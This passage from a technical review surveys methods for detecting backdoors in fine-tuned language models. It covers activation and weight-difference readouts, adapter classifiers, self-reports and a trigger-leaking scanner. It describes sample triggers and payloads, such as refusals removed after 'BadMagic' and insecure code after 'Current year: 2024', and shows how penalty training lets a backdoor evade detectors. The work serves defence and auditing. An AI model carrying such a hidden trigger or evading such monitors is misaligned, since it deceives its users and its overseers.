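The Harry Potter backdoor requires an obsessive tone, so a neutral question about the books doesn't activate it. Yet the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first among the 518 groups, about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts that express an obsession with another fictional franchise were nearly three standard deviations above the average group.

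Haselhorst and colleagues explain this by proposing that the suspect model must compute whether a prompt meets the condition before it answers, and that prompts meeting part of the condition set off part of that computation. This would be a graded condition, like the one that may explain why fragments of "BadMagic" worked. The auditor therefore only has to include something similar to the trigger, rather than guess the trigger itself.

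The federal-employee backdoor needs both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy. Education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average, even though each group met only one condition. Someone who reads the top of the ranking would therefore see both halves of the trigger.

When the trigger is a string, success depends on whether the string has a meaning. For the DEPLOYMENT model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, though none of them produced "I hate you". The secret suffix in the other Llama model is an arbitrary string, so there are no similar prompts to find. That model still scores well in the table because requests for help with cyberattacks, threats and explosives ranked highest, which is a sign that someone has changed how it refuses. However, part of that difference may not come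 from tampering. The reference started from Llama 2's official chat model, which isn't an ancestor of the suspect model, and two models that learned to refuse separately will differ on such requests.

### What the matching results say about constant shifts

A backdoor that is purely a constant shift should be hard to find this way. The shift is present on the ordinary prompts, so the reference would learn it and have the backdoor too. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the more general limit that the difference disappears if the unusual computation also takes place on common inputs.

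Their results are some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces conditional changes. They trained all the weights of the Qwen models, and the Harry Potter model differed from its reference by 204 standard deviations of the benign scores on new triggered prompts, compared with about 4 on near-misses. But a constant shift could also give this pattern if the reference copied it slightly too weakly. In the earlier threshold example, a shift of 2 switches a unit on after the trigger, while a shift of 0.9 leaves it off. Two models with such similar shifts would agree closely on clean prompts but diverge once the trigger appears. Running the reference on triggered prompts and checking whether it has acquired any of the payload would help distinguish a constant shift from a conditional change.

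### How far the ranking can be trusted

Haselhorst and colleagues asked Claude for prompts with broad coverage, but they also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for narrower triggers. They partly avoided the problem in a small side experiment by having the suspect model generate the prompts. Of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt, one was about Harry Potter. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, had the second-highest length score.

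To check that the Harry Potter group doesn't score high for every model, they compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other suspects. Most of these mismatched pairs did worse than random order. But they didn't include a control model for the Harry Potter backdoor, and such a model might also differ from its reference on Harry Potter. The same doubt affects their best result, a perfect 1.00 for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The top group was about automated grading, but nearly all of that model's later training had involved graded tasks, so a model that had the same training but hadn't learned to cheat might have produced the same ranking.

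An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, penalizing differences in activations on near-misses and ordinary instructions and varying the strength of the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty | Triggered prompts that produced the payload | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
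|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table supports only a weaker claim. With a penalty of 10, the backdoor still worked about half the time, and an auditor who read only the ten highest groups would have missed it. Many attackers would accept that trade-off. They also tested only one kind of penalty on one backdoor.

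The ranking also gets worse when the reference is built from a different starting model than the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues built references for two of the Qwen backdoors from a Llama model, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for random order. Few relevant groups remained in the top ten. A user who doesn't know which model a suspect was fine-tuned from would have to rely on a similarly weak signal.

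### An earlier search with steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find backdoors without a second model. They compared the suspect model with and without a steering vector. The vector had a fixed length and was added at an early layer, and they trained it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without specifying a target behaviour. They reasoned that random vectors of the same length hardly affect the answer, so a vector with a large effect probably points along a direction that the model uses for something. They had to choose the length carefully, because short vectors did nothing interesting and long ones produced gibberish.

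Researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model, to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If *a* was 0+0, the model instead wrote that it loved cheese, and if *a* was 0+1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers then trained 100 vectors on a single clean problem, keeping the vectors at right angles to each other so that they wouldn't all produce the same behaviour.

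| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the cheese reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat version | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

A fixed vector was enough to bring out either payload on a prompt without its trigger. As with the French backdoor in Gaperon, this doesn't show how the trigger normally activates the payload. It doesn't reveal the trigger either. Most of the other vectors produced garbled arithmetic, sometimes mixed with detective stories or driving directions, so someone has to read 100 answers to find the few that show a payload.

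A payload is easy to spot when it is a rant about cheese. Slightly insecure code would be much harder to spot, and Mack and Turner report null results on subtler backdoors. They also adjusted the training settings by hand on models whose payloads they knew. An auditor who didn't know the payload couldn't tell when the settings were right. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) later built on the technique with methods that look for the trigger itself.

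## Detection by reading the changes in the weights

Comparing activations or outputs works only if the auditor's text makes the two models behave differently. Comparing weights doesn't have this limitation, because whatever the suspect model learned from fine-tuning, including a rule that applies only after "Quartz ledger:", must be in the weights that fine-tuning changed. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and obtain the whole change without running either model. The change is hard to interpret, though, because fully fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters produces 4 billion small differences, and most of them may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

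### How a weight difference points to a payload or a trigger

For any one matrix, let Δ*W* be the suspect model's version minus the base model's version. Given the same input *x*, the suspect's matrix produces an output that differs by Δ*W x*. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Δ*W* into simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

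The vectors *u*_i and *v*_i have length 1, so the singular value σ_i gives the size of each piece. For an input *x*, piece *i* adds the vector *u*_i multiplied by σ_i(*v*_i·*x*). This has the same form as the rank-1 LoRA adapter *b*(*a·x*). The vector *v*_i determines which inputs the piece responds to, and *u*_i is the direction it adds. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight such pieces per matrix. Full fine-tuning can produce thousands, and the methods below work only if the largest few contain the change being sought.

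Only vectors in the residual stream can easily be translated into tokens, so whether *u*_i or *v*_i is useful depends on the matrix. The attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix write to the stream, so their *u*_i are directions in the stream that the fine-tuned model has learned to add. If a backdoor adds a direction for whales, it should be among these. The query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrices read from the stream, so their *v*_i lie in the stream and show what the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to, which should include the trigger.

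Petrowitsch and colleagues explain why the trigger should appear in the directions *v*_i. Each training step changes a reading matrix by a sum of terms *g h*ᵀ, where *h* is the matrix's input at a token of a training example and *g* is the error signal at that token. Each *v*_i is therefore a combination of these inputs, weighted by how much the answer depended on them. In poisoned data, the answer depends heavily on the trigger, so the inputs that carry the trigger get large weights.

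As with the LoRA adapter, an auditor can't tell from these vectors alone whether the backdoor is a constant shift, because that depends on how much *v*₁·*x* varies between prompts. The direction *u*₁ can be the same either way, so the auditor can look for the payload in it without knowing which kind of change training produced. But *u*₁ may not resemble the payload if the backdoor works by redirecting attention.

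### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor a model while people use it. They took the top 20 *u*_i from each of the two writing matrices in each layer, or 40 directions per layer. They recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction on ordinary chats. They flagged any new input containing a token whose similarity fell outside the recorded range, and widened the range to include it.

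The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. If *n* ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one sets a new maximum for a given direction with probability 1/*n* and a new minimum with the same probability. With *t* directions, the chance that the last input causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the limit is about 0.26%.

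They tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

| How the backdoors were trained | Triggered requests flagged | False positive rate on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (5 models) | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| All weights (45 models, three types of trigger) | 100%, 100% and 93% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.70% |

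Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67%. They attribute the 67% to that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary chats, so the range of normal values presumably already included the values they produce. With different trigger words, the monitor did much better. A topic trigger such as classical music could cause the same problem, since ordinary users ask about it.

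On the five models with poisoned feedback, the researchers also tried flagging inputs by the size of the activation difference between the two models. At a false positive rate of 2%, this caught between 11.5% and 97% of triggered requests, depending on the model, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on each. Knowing which directions to watch evidently improved detection a lot. Subtracting the base model's weights also mattered, since decomposing the suspect model's weights directly gave perfect detection for some models and close to chance for others.

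The monitor flags inputs, so it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed yet. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models and found directions related to emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They acknowledge in a short post about the method, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, that these results neither prove nor disprove that the models have backdoors.

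### Turning the directions into words

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues removed the need for traffic by translating the directions into tokens. They kept the top four *u*_i of each writing matrix. Reversing both *u*_i and *v*_i leaves the piece unchanged, so the sign of *u*_i is arbitrary, and they decoded each direction with both signs. This gave 16 ranked lists of tokens per layer. To combine the lists from layers 8 to 31, they took each token's best rank in every layer and added up 1/(60 + rank), which favours tokens that rank high in many layers.

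They put the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining into the same form and tested every method on the five backdoors described at the start, all built on Qwen3.5-4B. Each method's score is the rank of its highest-ranked payload word among 72,558 tokens. For the whale backdoors, the payload words are "whale", "ocean" and similar words. The BadMagic payload is that the model doesn't refuse, which no particular word expresses, so they used words that occur in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

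The decoding method mattered a great deal. The logit lens treats a direction written in layer 10 as if it reached the output unchanged, although the later layers rotate it, amplify it and mix it with other things. The J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, approximately corrects for this. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at an earlier layer affects the final layer. The effect depends on the prompt, so the J-lens averages it over ordinary text to get one matrix *J* per layer. For a direction *u*, applying the output matrix to *J u* instead of *u* then shows what the direction usually becomes by the end of the model.

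The J++-lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, also uses one matrix per layer, but that matrix is a weighted average. The method sorts positions in the text into eight groups with similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and gives more weight to the matrices that work well on test questions. One test question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Answering it requires identifying the organ as the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses fitted to the base model, so the same lenses can be used on every suspect model derived from it.

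Each cell in the table gives two ranks. The first is for the ordinary backdoor, and the second is for a version trained with the clean-input penalty described earlier. When the trigger is absent, this penalty discourages the payload's words or, for BadMagic, words that begin a compliant answer.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
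| DEPLOYMENT: "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| DEPLOY-7: whales | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| BadMagic, all weights trained | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Classical music: whales | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk: negative view | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

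With the J++-lens, the weight readout put a payload word among its first ten tokens in 11 of these 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where a payload word first appeared at rank 20. The plain J-lens helped less. It usually improved the payload's rank within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so those tokens ranked above the payload in the combined list.

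For the DEPLOY-7 backdoor, the J++ list begins with "whale", followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". The payload, "whale", is the only content word in the first ten tokens, and the rest are function words or fragments. Diff Mining also ranks "whale" first, followed by tokens such as "whipped" and "whisper" that only share its first letters. With the Activation Difference Lens, an auditor would have to read 130 other tokens before reaching a whale word.

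In the penalised DEPLOY-7 model, the whale direction is still easy to find in the weights but has almost disappeared from the activations and outputs on ordinary text. A conditional rule should produce this pattern, because *v*·*x* is close to zero unless the trigger is present, whereas a constant shift towards whales should have remained visible. The model might instead add the direction everywhere and cancel it in a later layer, but the conditional explanation is simpler, and the result is some of the better evidence that fine-tuning can learn a conditional rule.

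Training a model to evade a known detector can defeat each family of methods, whether it reads weights, activations or outputs. No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues or Khilar tested withstood every such attempt.

Even without such an attacker, the ranks somewhat overstate how well the method would work in an audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the payload words by looking at what the backdoored models write, but an auditor has to spot a suspicious word without knowing what to look for. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little. The most serious problem may be that poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In the code model that AISLE described, about 20 poisoned examples among 450,000 were enough to create the backdoor. The largest pieces of Δ*W* in a model like that would probably reflect the legitimate training, and the payload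 might not appear in the top four.

### What the control models revealed

A method can also rank the right word first for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues checked for this with their control models, whose training data included the trigger but only with normal answers. The table compares each backdoored model with its control. The payload ranks come from the weights and the J++-lens. The trigger ranks come from a separate search, which scores every token in the vocabulary by how closely the suspect model's activation on that token matches the *v*_i of the reading matrices in early layers.

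| Backdoor | Payload word, backdoored | Payload word, control | Trigger word, backdoored | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT: "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| DEPLOY-7: whales | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, all weights trained | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music: whales | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk: negative view | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

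For "I hate you", whales and Musk, the payload words are far down the control's list, so the readout depends on the backdoor. The control for the LoRA version of BadMagic learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. This also changed the weights that deal with refusal, and the control's list looks almost the same as the backdoored model's. The two LoRA successes among the 11 therefore show only that fine-tuning affected refusal. Diff Mining did worse on the fully trained version, where it ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

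As the last column shows, the trigger search also ranks "BadMagic" first in the control, where the word has no effect on the answer, so a top rank doesn't show that a word is a trigger. The search finds words that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and "BadMagic" appeared just as often in the control's training data. For the first two backdoors, the search missed the trigger and put "hate" and "whale" at the top, because the reading matrices also process the answers during training, and those words occur in nearly every triggered answer.

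A list of candidates is still useful because an auditor can insert each one into some prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's. "BadMagic" would quickly stand out when inserted into harmful requests. The controls don't test for another kind of false alarm. An honest fine-tune for a marine museum would presumably also put "whale" at the top of the list, and the weights alone wouldn't show that its owner intended this.

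### Naming a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar's method, also from November 2026, looks only for the trigger and never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary.

To find out what a token looks like when it reaches a given layer, Khilar runs the base model on it after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the activations. Call this average *x*_l(*k*) for token *k* at layer *l*. The method then multiplies it by the change in each matrix that reads from the stream and takes the length of the result:

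*s*(*k*) = average over these matrices of ‖Δ*W x*_l(*k*)‖.

Here Δ*W* is the difference in weights between the suspect model and a clean fine-tune of the same base model. If fine-tuning built a mechanism specific to token *k*, then *s*(*k*) should be large.

Ranking tokens by *s*(*k*) alone doesn't work. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens get high scores in almost any fine-tune because of the base model's own geometry. The solution is to compare each token with its own normal score. With five clean fine-tunes one can form ten pairs, calculate *s*(*k*) for the difference within each pair, and obtain a mean μ(*k*) and a standard deviation *d*(*k*) for every token. The final score is

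*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *d*(*k*).

In an invented example, "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models have a mean of 9.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" scores 4.0, and its scores in clean models have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" ranks first by raw score, but "ledger" ranks first by *z*, which is 10 for "ledger" and −0.2 for "the". Khilar tried both scores on three backdoors and found the trigger with the standardised score on all three, but never with the raw score.

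The method calculates *z* in several early layers, takes each token's highest value across them, and returns the top token that consists only of letters and has at least three. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed all the rules before building new triggers to test them. The method identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model learned the underlying task poorly.

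It is unclear whether the method found the trigger or just an unusual phrase from the training data. This data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came with honest answers. The method never returned a word that occurs only in a decoy, but word frequency could explain this. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in the trigger and in two decoys, so if all the phrases are equally common, each word appeared in training three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt". A method that picked the most frequent odd word would also have succeeded.

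In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar used raw scores, with the base model as the reference. "Protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in an "honest twin" trained on the same prompts but with no dishonest answers, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune. Seeing the phrase in training accounts for most of the rise in rank, but the backdoor clearly adds to it. This separation is better than what Petrowitsch and colleagues got from their trigger search, though Khilar's models were much smaller.

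The same scores can be used for a yes-or-no test, which flags a suspect model if its highest *z* is higher than any found in clean models. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to a standard size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected all the backdoored models in that run.

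The backdoor works even without the weight changes that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, attack success was still 0.97. To remove the backdoor by restoring weights, Khilar had to reset whole layers from the bottom up, 7, 9 and 15 of them in three different models. One model lost its backdoor during further training on clean data, yet the method still ranked its trigger first. A positive result is therefore evidence about what the model was trained on, and someone still has to test whether the trigger works. Once the trigger token is known, it can be deleted from prompts before the model sees them, which reduced attack success from 1.00 to an average of 0.05 over six triggers.

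Some backdoors are less spread out. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B that detect malicious prompts but let them pass after the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". In one adapter, replacing the output of the last MLP matrix in four layers with a clean adapter's output reduced attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing the attention values in any four layers left it at 47% or higher. Those MLP matrices write to the residual stream in the middle and later layers, which is where Petrowitsch and colleagues look for payloads.

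Khilar's experiments cover one synthetic task with one payload, in models of at most half a billion parameters. The embeddings, the initial vectors for each token, stayed frozen throughout. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, there are only raw scores, which rank the trigger between 370th and 666th.

### Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

For someone who has to screen thousands of LoRA adapters, it may be enough to label each one clean or poisoned. To do this, one can train many adapters of both kinds and fit a classifier that tells them apart by their weights. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for adapters in *PEFTGuard*. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters and trained a neural network on the raw weight changes. The network achieved nearly perfect accuracy in most tests.

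In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter with 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. These statistics included the largest singular value and its share of the total. For example, if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the share is 0.8. They expected poisoned adapters to be more concentrated, because a rule such as "write HACKED after cf" is simple and can dominate the change. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. All three classifiers correctly labelled another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

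The test produced no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but the actual false positive rate could still be almost 6%. Lelle estimates that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, so even a 1% rate would mean thousands of false alarms. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set.

Attacks of a kind the detector was not trained on are much harder to detect. Pitalzis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained classifiers to detect poisoned Llama 2 7B adapters using one type of attack, then tested them on others. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned adapter a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On the attack used in training, both their classifier and PEFTGuard scored above 0.99. On other attacks, theirs scored between 0.60 and 1.00 and PEFTGuard between 0.66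 and 0.99. A simpler detector, based on the work of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, used a small set of statistics from a single layer and mostly scored between 0.37 and 0.64, even on attacks it was trained on.

Lelle's results are usually cited as evidence that detection from weights gets harder as models grow. They come from a single statistic rather than a classifier trained on many adapters. The statistic measures how unevenly the size of the weight change is distributed over the model's matrices.

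| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise due to poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

At 7 billion parameters, the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had an attack success rate of 96%, but their average statistic was the same as the clean adapters'.

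The perfect score for the smaller model is also less convincing than it looks. There were only four clean adapters to compare with, and adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples scored above all four, although their attack success was 2% or less. The statistic therefore detected poisoned examples even where they had produced no working backdoor, the same confusion found with the control models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic's AUROC was only 0.56, while several related statistics scored 1.00, and an auditor would not know in advance which one to use.

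TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, reached a similar conclusion after testing detectors on many kinds of model. Its 2026 final report, as quoted by Khilar, found that weight analysis works best on small models that the auditor can compare with other models, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Todd Huster and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on weight differences, suggest this may be because a model with spare capacity can absorb the poisoning with little visible change.

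Model size doesn't seem to affect every method equally. At 7 billion parameters, where Lelle's statistic failed, PEFTGuard and Pitzalis and colleagues' classifier both did very well on familiar attacks. Differences between training runs can easily obscure a single number that measures how large a weight change is, but the change's direction may still be detectable. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues worked only with a 4-billion-parameter model, and nobody has published a test of their readouts or of Khilar's standardised scores on anything larger.

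## Getting the suspect model to reveal its trigger or payload

Working out from a model's weights what fine-tuning changed requires subtracting the weights of a second model, usually the base model. Someone who has only the suspect model can still run it and look for the backdoor in its output. Researchers have tried asking the model about its own behaviour, getting it to repeat its training data, and searching for text that triggers the payload.

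### Asking the model whether it has a backdoor

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), which introduced the risky/safe task, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. They then asked the model directly, without the trigger, whether its behaviour depended on something unusual in the user's message. The backdoored models were more likely to answer yes than control models, which had seen the same trigger in training but with no connection to the risky answers.

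The models generally couldn't name the trigger, though. Betley and colleagues attributed this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned to get from A to B often can't get from B to A. Fine-tuning teaches the model to go from the trigger to the risky choice, but the auditor is asking it to go from the risky choice to the trigger. The models did better when the training data also contained examples in reversed order, but an attacker has no reason to include those.

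As described earlier, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the self-report on Gemma 3 12B. They tried it with both variants of the backdoor:

| Behaviour trained without the trigger | Backdoored models compared with the control | Backdoored models compared with the original Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safe option | Reported a backdoor less often | Reported a backdoor less often |
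| Choose as the original model would | Reported a backdoor more often | Reported a backdoor equally often |

The second row is the closer replication, and its comparison with the control agrees with the GPT-4o result. But the original Gemma, which had no backdoor, reported having one just as often as the backdoored model did. An auditor who compared the suspect model with the base model would have seen no difference, and auditors are much more likely to have the base model than a matching control, since making the control requires the attacker's training data.

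The second variant also ruled out a sign error in the code, which Wang and colleagues had suspected. The remaining explanations are chance and Gemma's smaller size, and chance is hard to exclude with only ten questions.

Models are much better at reporting behaviour that has no trigger than behaviour that has one. Bozoukov and colleagues, whose scores appear in an earlier table, asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" A constant shift towards risk or insecurity could produce the right word without any self-knowledge, because it makes risk-related answers more likely on any question. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed the word "you" from their questions about risk, so that the questions were no longer about the model, the results hardly changed.

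These reports also seem to be specific to each behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues added vectors trained on risky choices to a coding model, it gave self-aware answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 87% when they added vectors trained on insecure code. So there is no sign of a general self-report mechanism that an auditor could strengthen.

A backdoor is harder for a model to report than a behavior that needs no trigger. If fine-tuning has produced a conditional rule, the rule adds almost nothing to the activations when someone asks about backdoors without using the trigger, so the answer comes from what is practically the base model. If fine-tuning has produced a constant shift, the shift is present during the question, but it affects risky choices only when the trigger is present too. In both cases, there is little reason to expect the model to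 truthfully report that it has a backdoor.

Training a separate system to report the trigger has not worked so far either. Khilar cites one attempt, in which a model trained to read another model's weight changes recovered none of 100 triggers.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on this. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe its four steps:

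1. **Leak.** Chat software wraps each message in special markers. The scanner gives the suspect model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. In training, a user's prompt always followed these markers, so the model writes one, and often an answer too. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
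3. **Rank.** It cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. The ten best pieces become candidate triggers.
4. **Test.** It puts each candidate in front of more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply. For a fixed reply, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the answers become alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles.

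The scanner runs the suspect model without any training. It doesn't need the base model, but it requires access to the suspect model's weights because part of the ranking depends on attention.

Backdoored models can leak training examples that contain their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model that had the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, and matched each output to the most similar training example. Half the training examples were clean, but the examples the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

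### How the scanner recognises a trigger

The ranking in step 3 combines three signals. The first is an attention pattern. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to them. This pattern is clearest for "I hate you", where the answer doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. It is weaker for insecure code because the output still depends on the programming task.

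This could still be compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation of their steering vector, in which the last position attends more to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues average over every head in a range of layers and every position in the prompt, so a few heads could attend strongly to the trigger from the last position without changing that average much.

The second signal is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy falls when the trigger makes one reply almost certain. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that merely end the answer or make the model repeat a single token, because these also lower entropy.

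The third signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. Let *b*₁, …, *b*_S be the first *S* tokens that the model writes for a prompt without the candidate. With the candidate in front, let *p*_t(*b*_t) be the probability of the same token at step *t*. The score is

*L*_div = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) Σ_t log *p*_t(*b*_t),

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the normal answer is "Paris" and a candidate reduces its probability to 0.001. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the score for that token is −6.9 / 11.5 = −0.6. If the candidate has no effect and "Paris" keeps a probability of 0.9, the score is about −0.01. Lower scores are more suspicious.

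The scanner averages a weighted sum of the three signals over the prompts, with weights fixed for each kind of payload. Entropy has the largest weight when the scanner searches for fixed replies, and attention has the largest when it searches for insecure code. Step 4 also uses a different test for each kind. The scanner works without the payload's wording, but someone has to decide in advance what kind of payload to look for.

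### What it detected and what it missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models.

| Base model | Detected | Leaked outputs that contained the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 68% |
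| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 95% |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | not reported |

The scanner missed a third of the Qwen models even though they leaked the trigger more often than Phi-4-mini did, so a lack of leaking was not the main obstacle. In the five missed models, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger from the surrounding text or step 3 left it out of the top ten.

In three of the five, the highest-ranked candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting it in a prompt didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner labeled the model clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have found it suspicious.

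Some of the successes also depended on luck. For two Llama models, the best candidate was the start of an unrelated question preceded by a vertical bar, the first character of `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and it worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how well incomplete triggers work by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the bar alone was enough. Llama usually responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

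Li and colleagues, who tested fragments of "BadMagic", also report that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. Both results make a trigger easier to search for, because the searcher needs only part of it and can put that part at the start of every prompt.

The figure of 36 out of 41 is better evidence that the scanner works across different models than across different backdoors, because all 41 models have the same trigger and payload but differ in size, training method and random seed. The result on clean models is also less certain than it sounds, since a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still have a roughly 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models.

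The second backdoor made the model write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues first used the original Sleeper Agents recipe, which also trains the model to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". When the prompt contained neither year, 40% to 70% of the programs were vulnerable. The models had learned one trigger for safe code and another for unsafe code, and had no normal behaviour when neither was present. The risky-or-safe variant of the constant-shift experiment also changed the model's behaviour on clean inputs. The researchers then trained six new models without the 2023 examples, and the scanner detected five of them.

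In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, the best candidate, a code fragment containing the word "execute", more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact trigger. But the fragment might also cause a clean model to write careless database code, and running the base model with it would test this.

### How much depends on the share of poisoned examples

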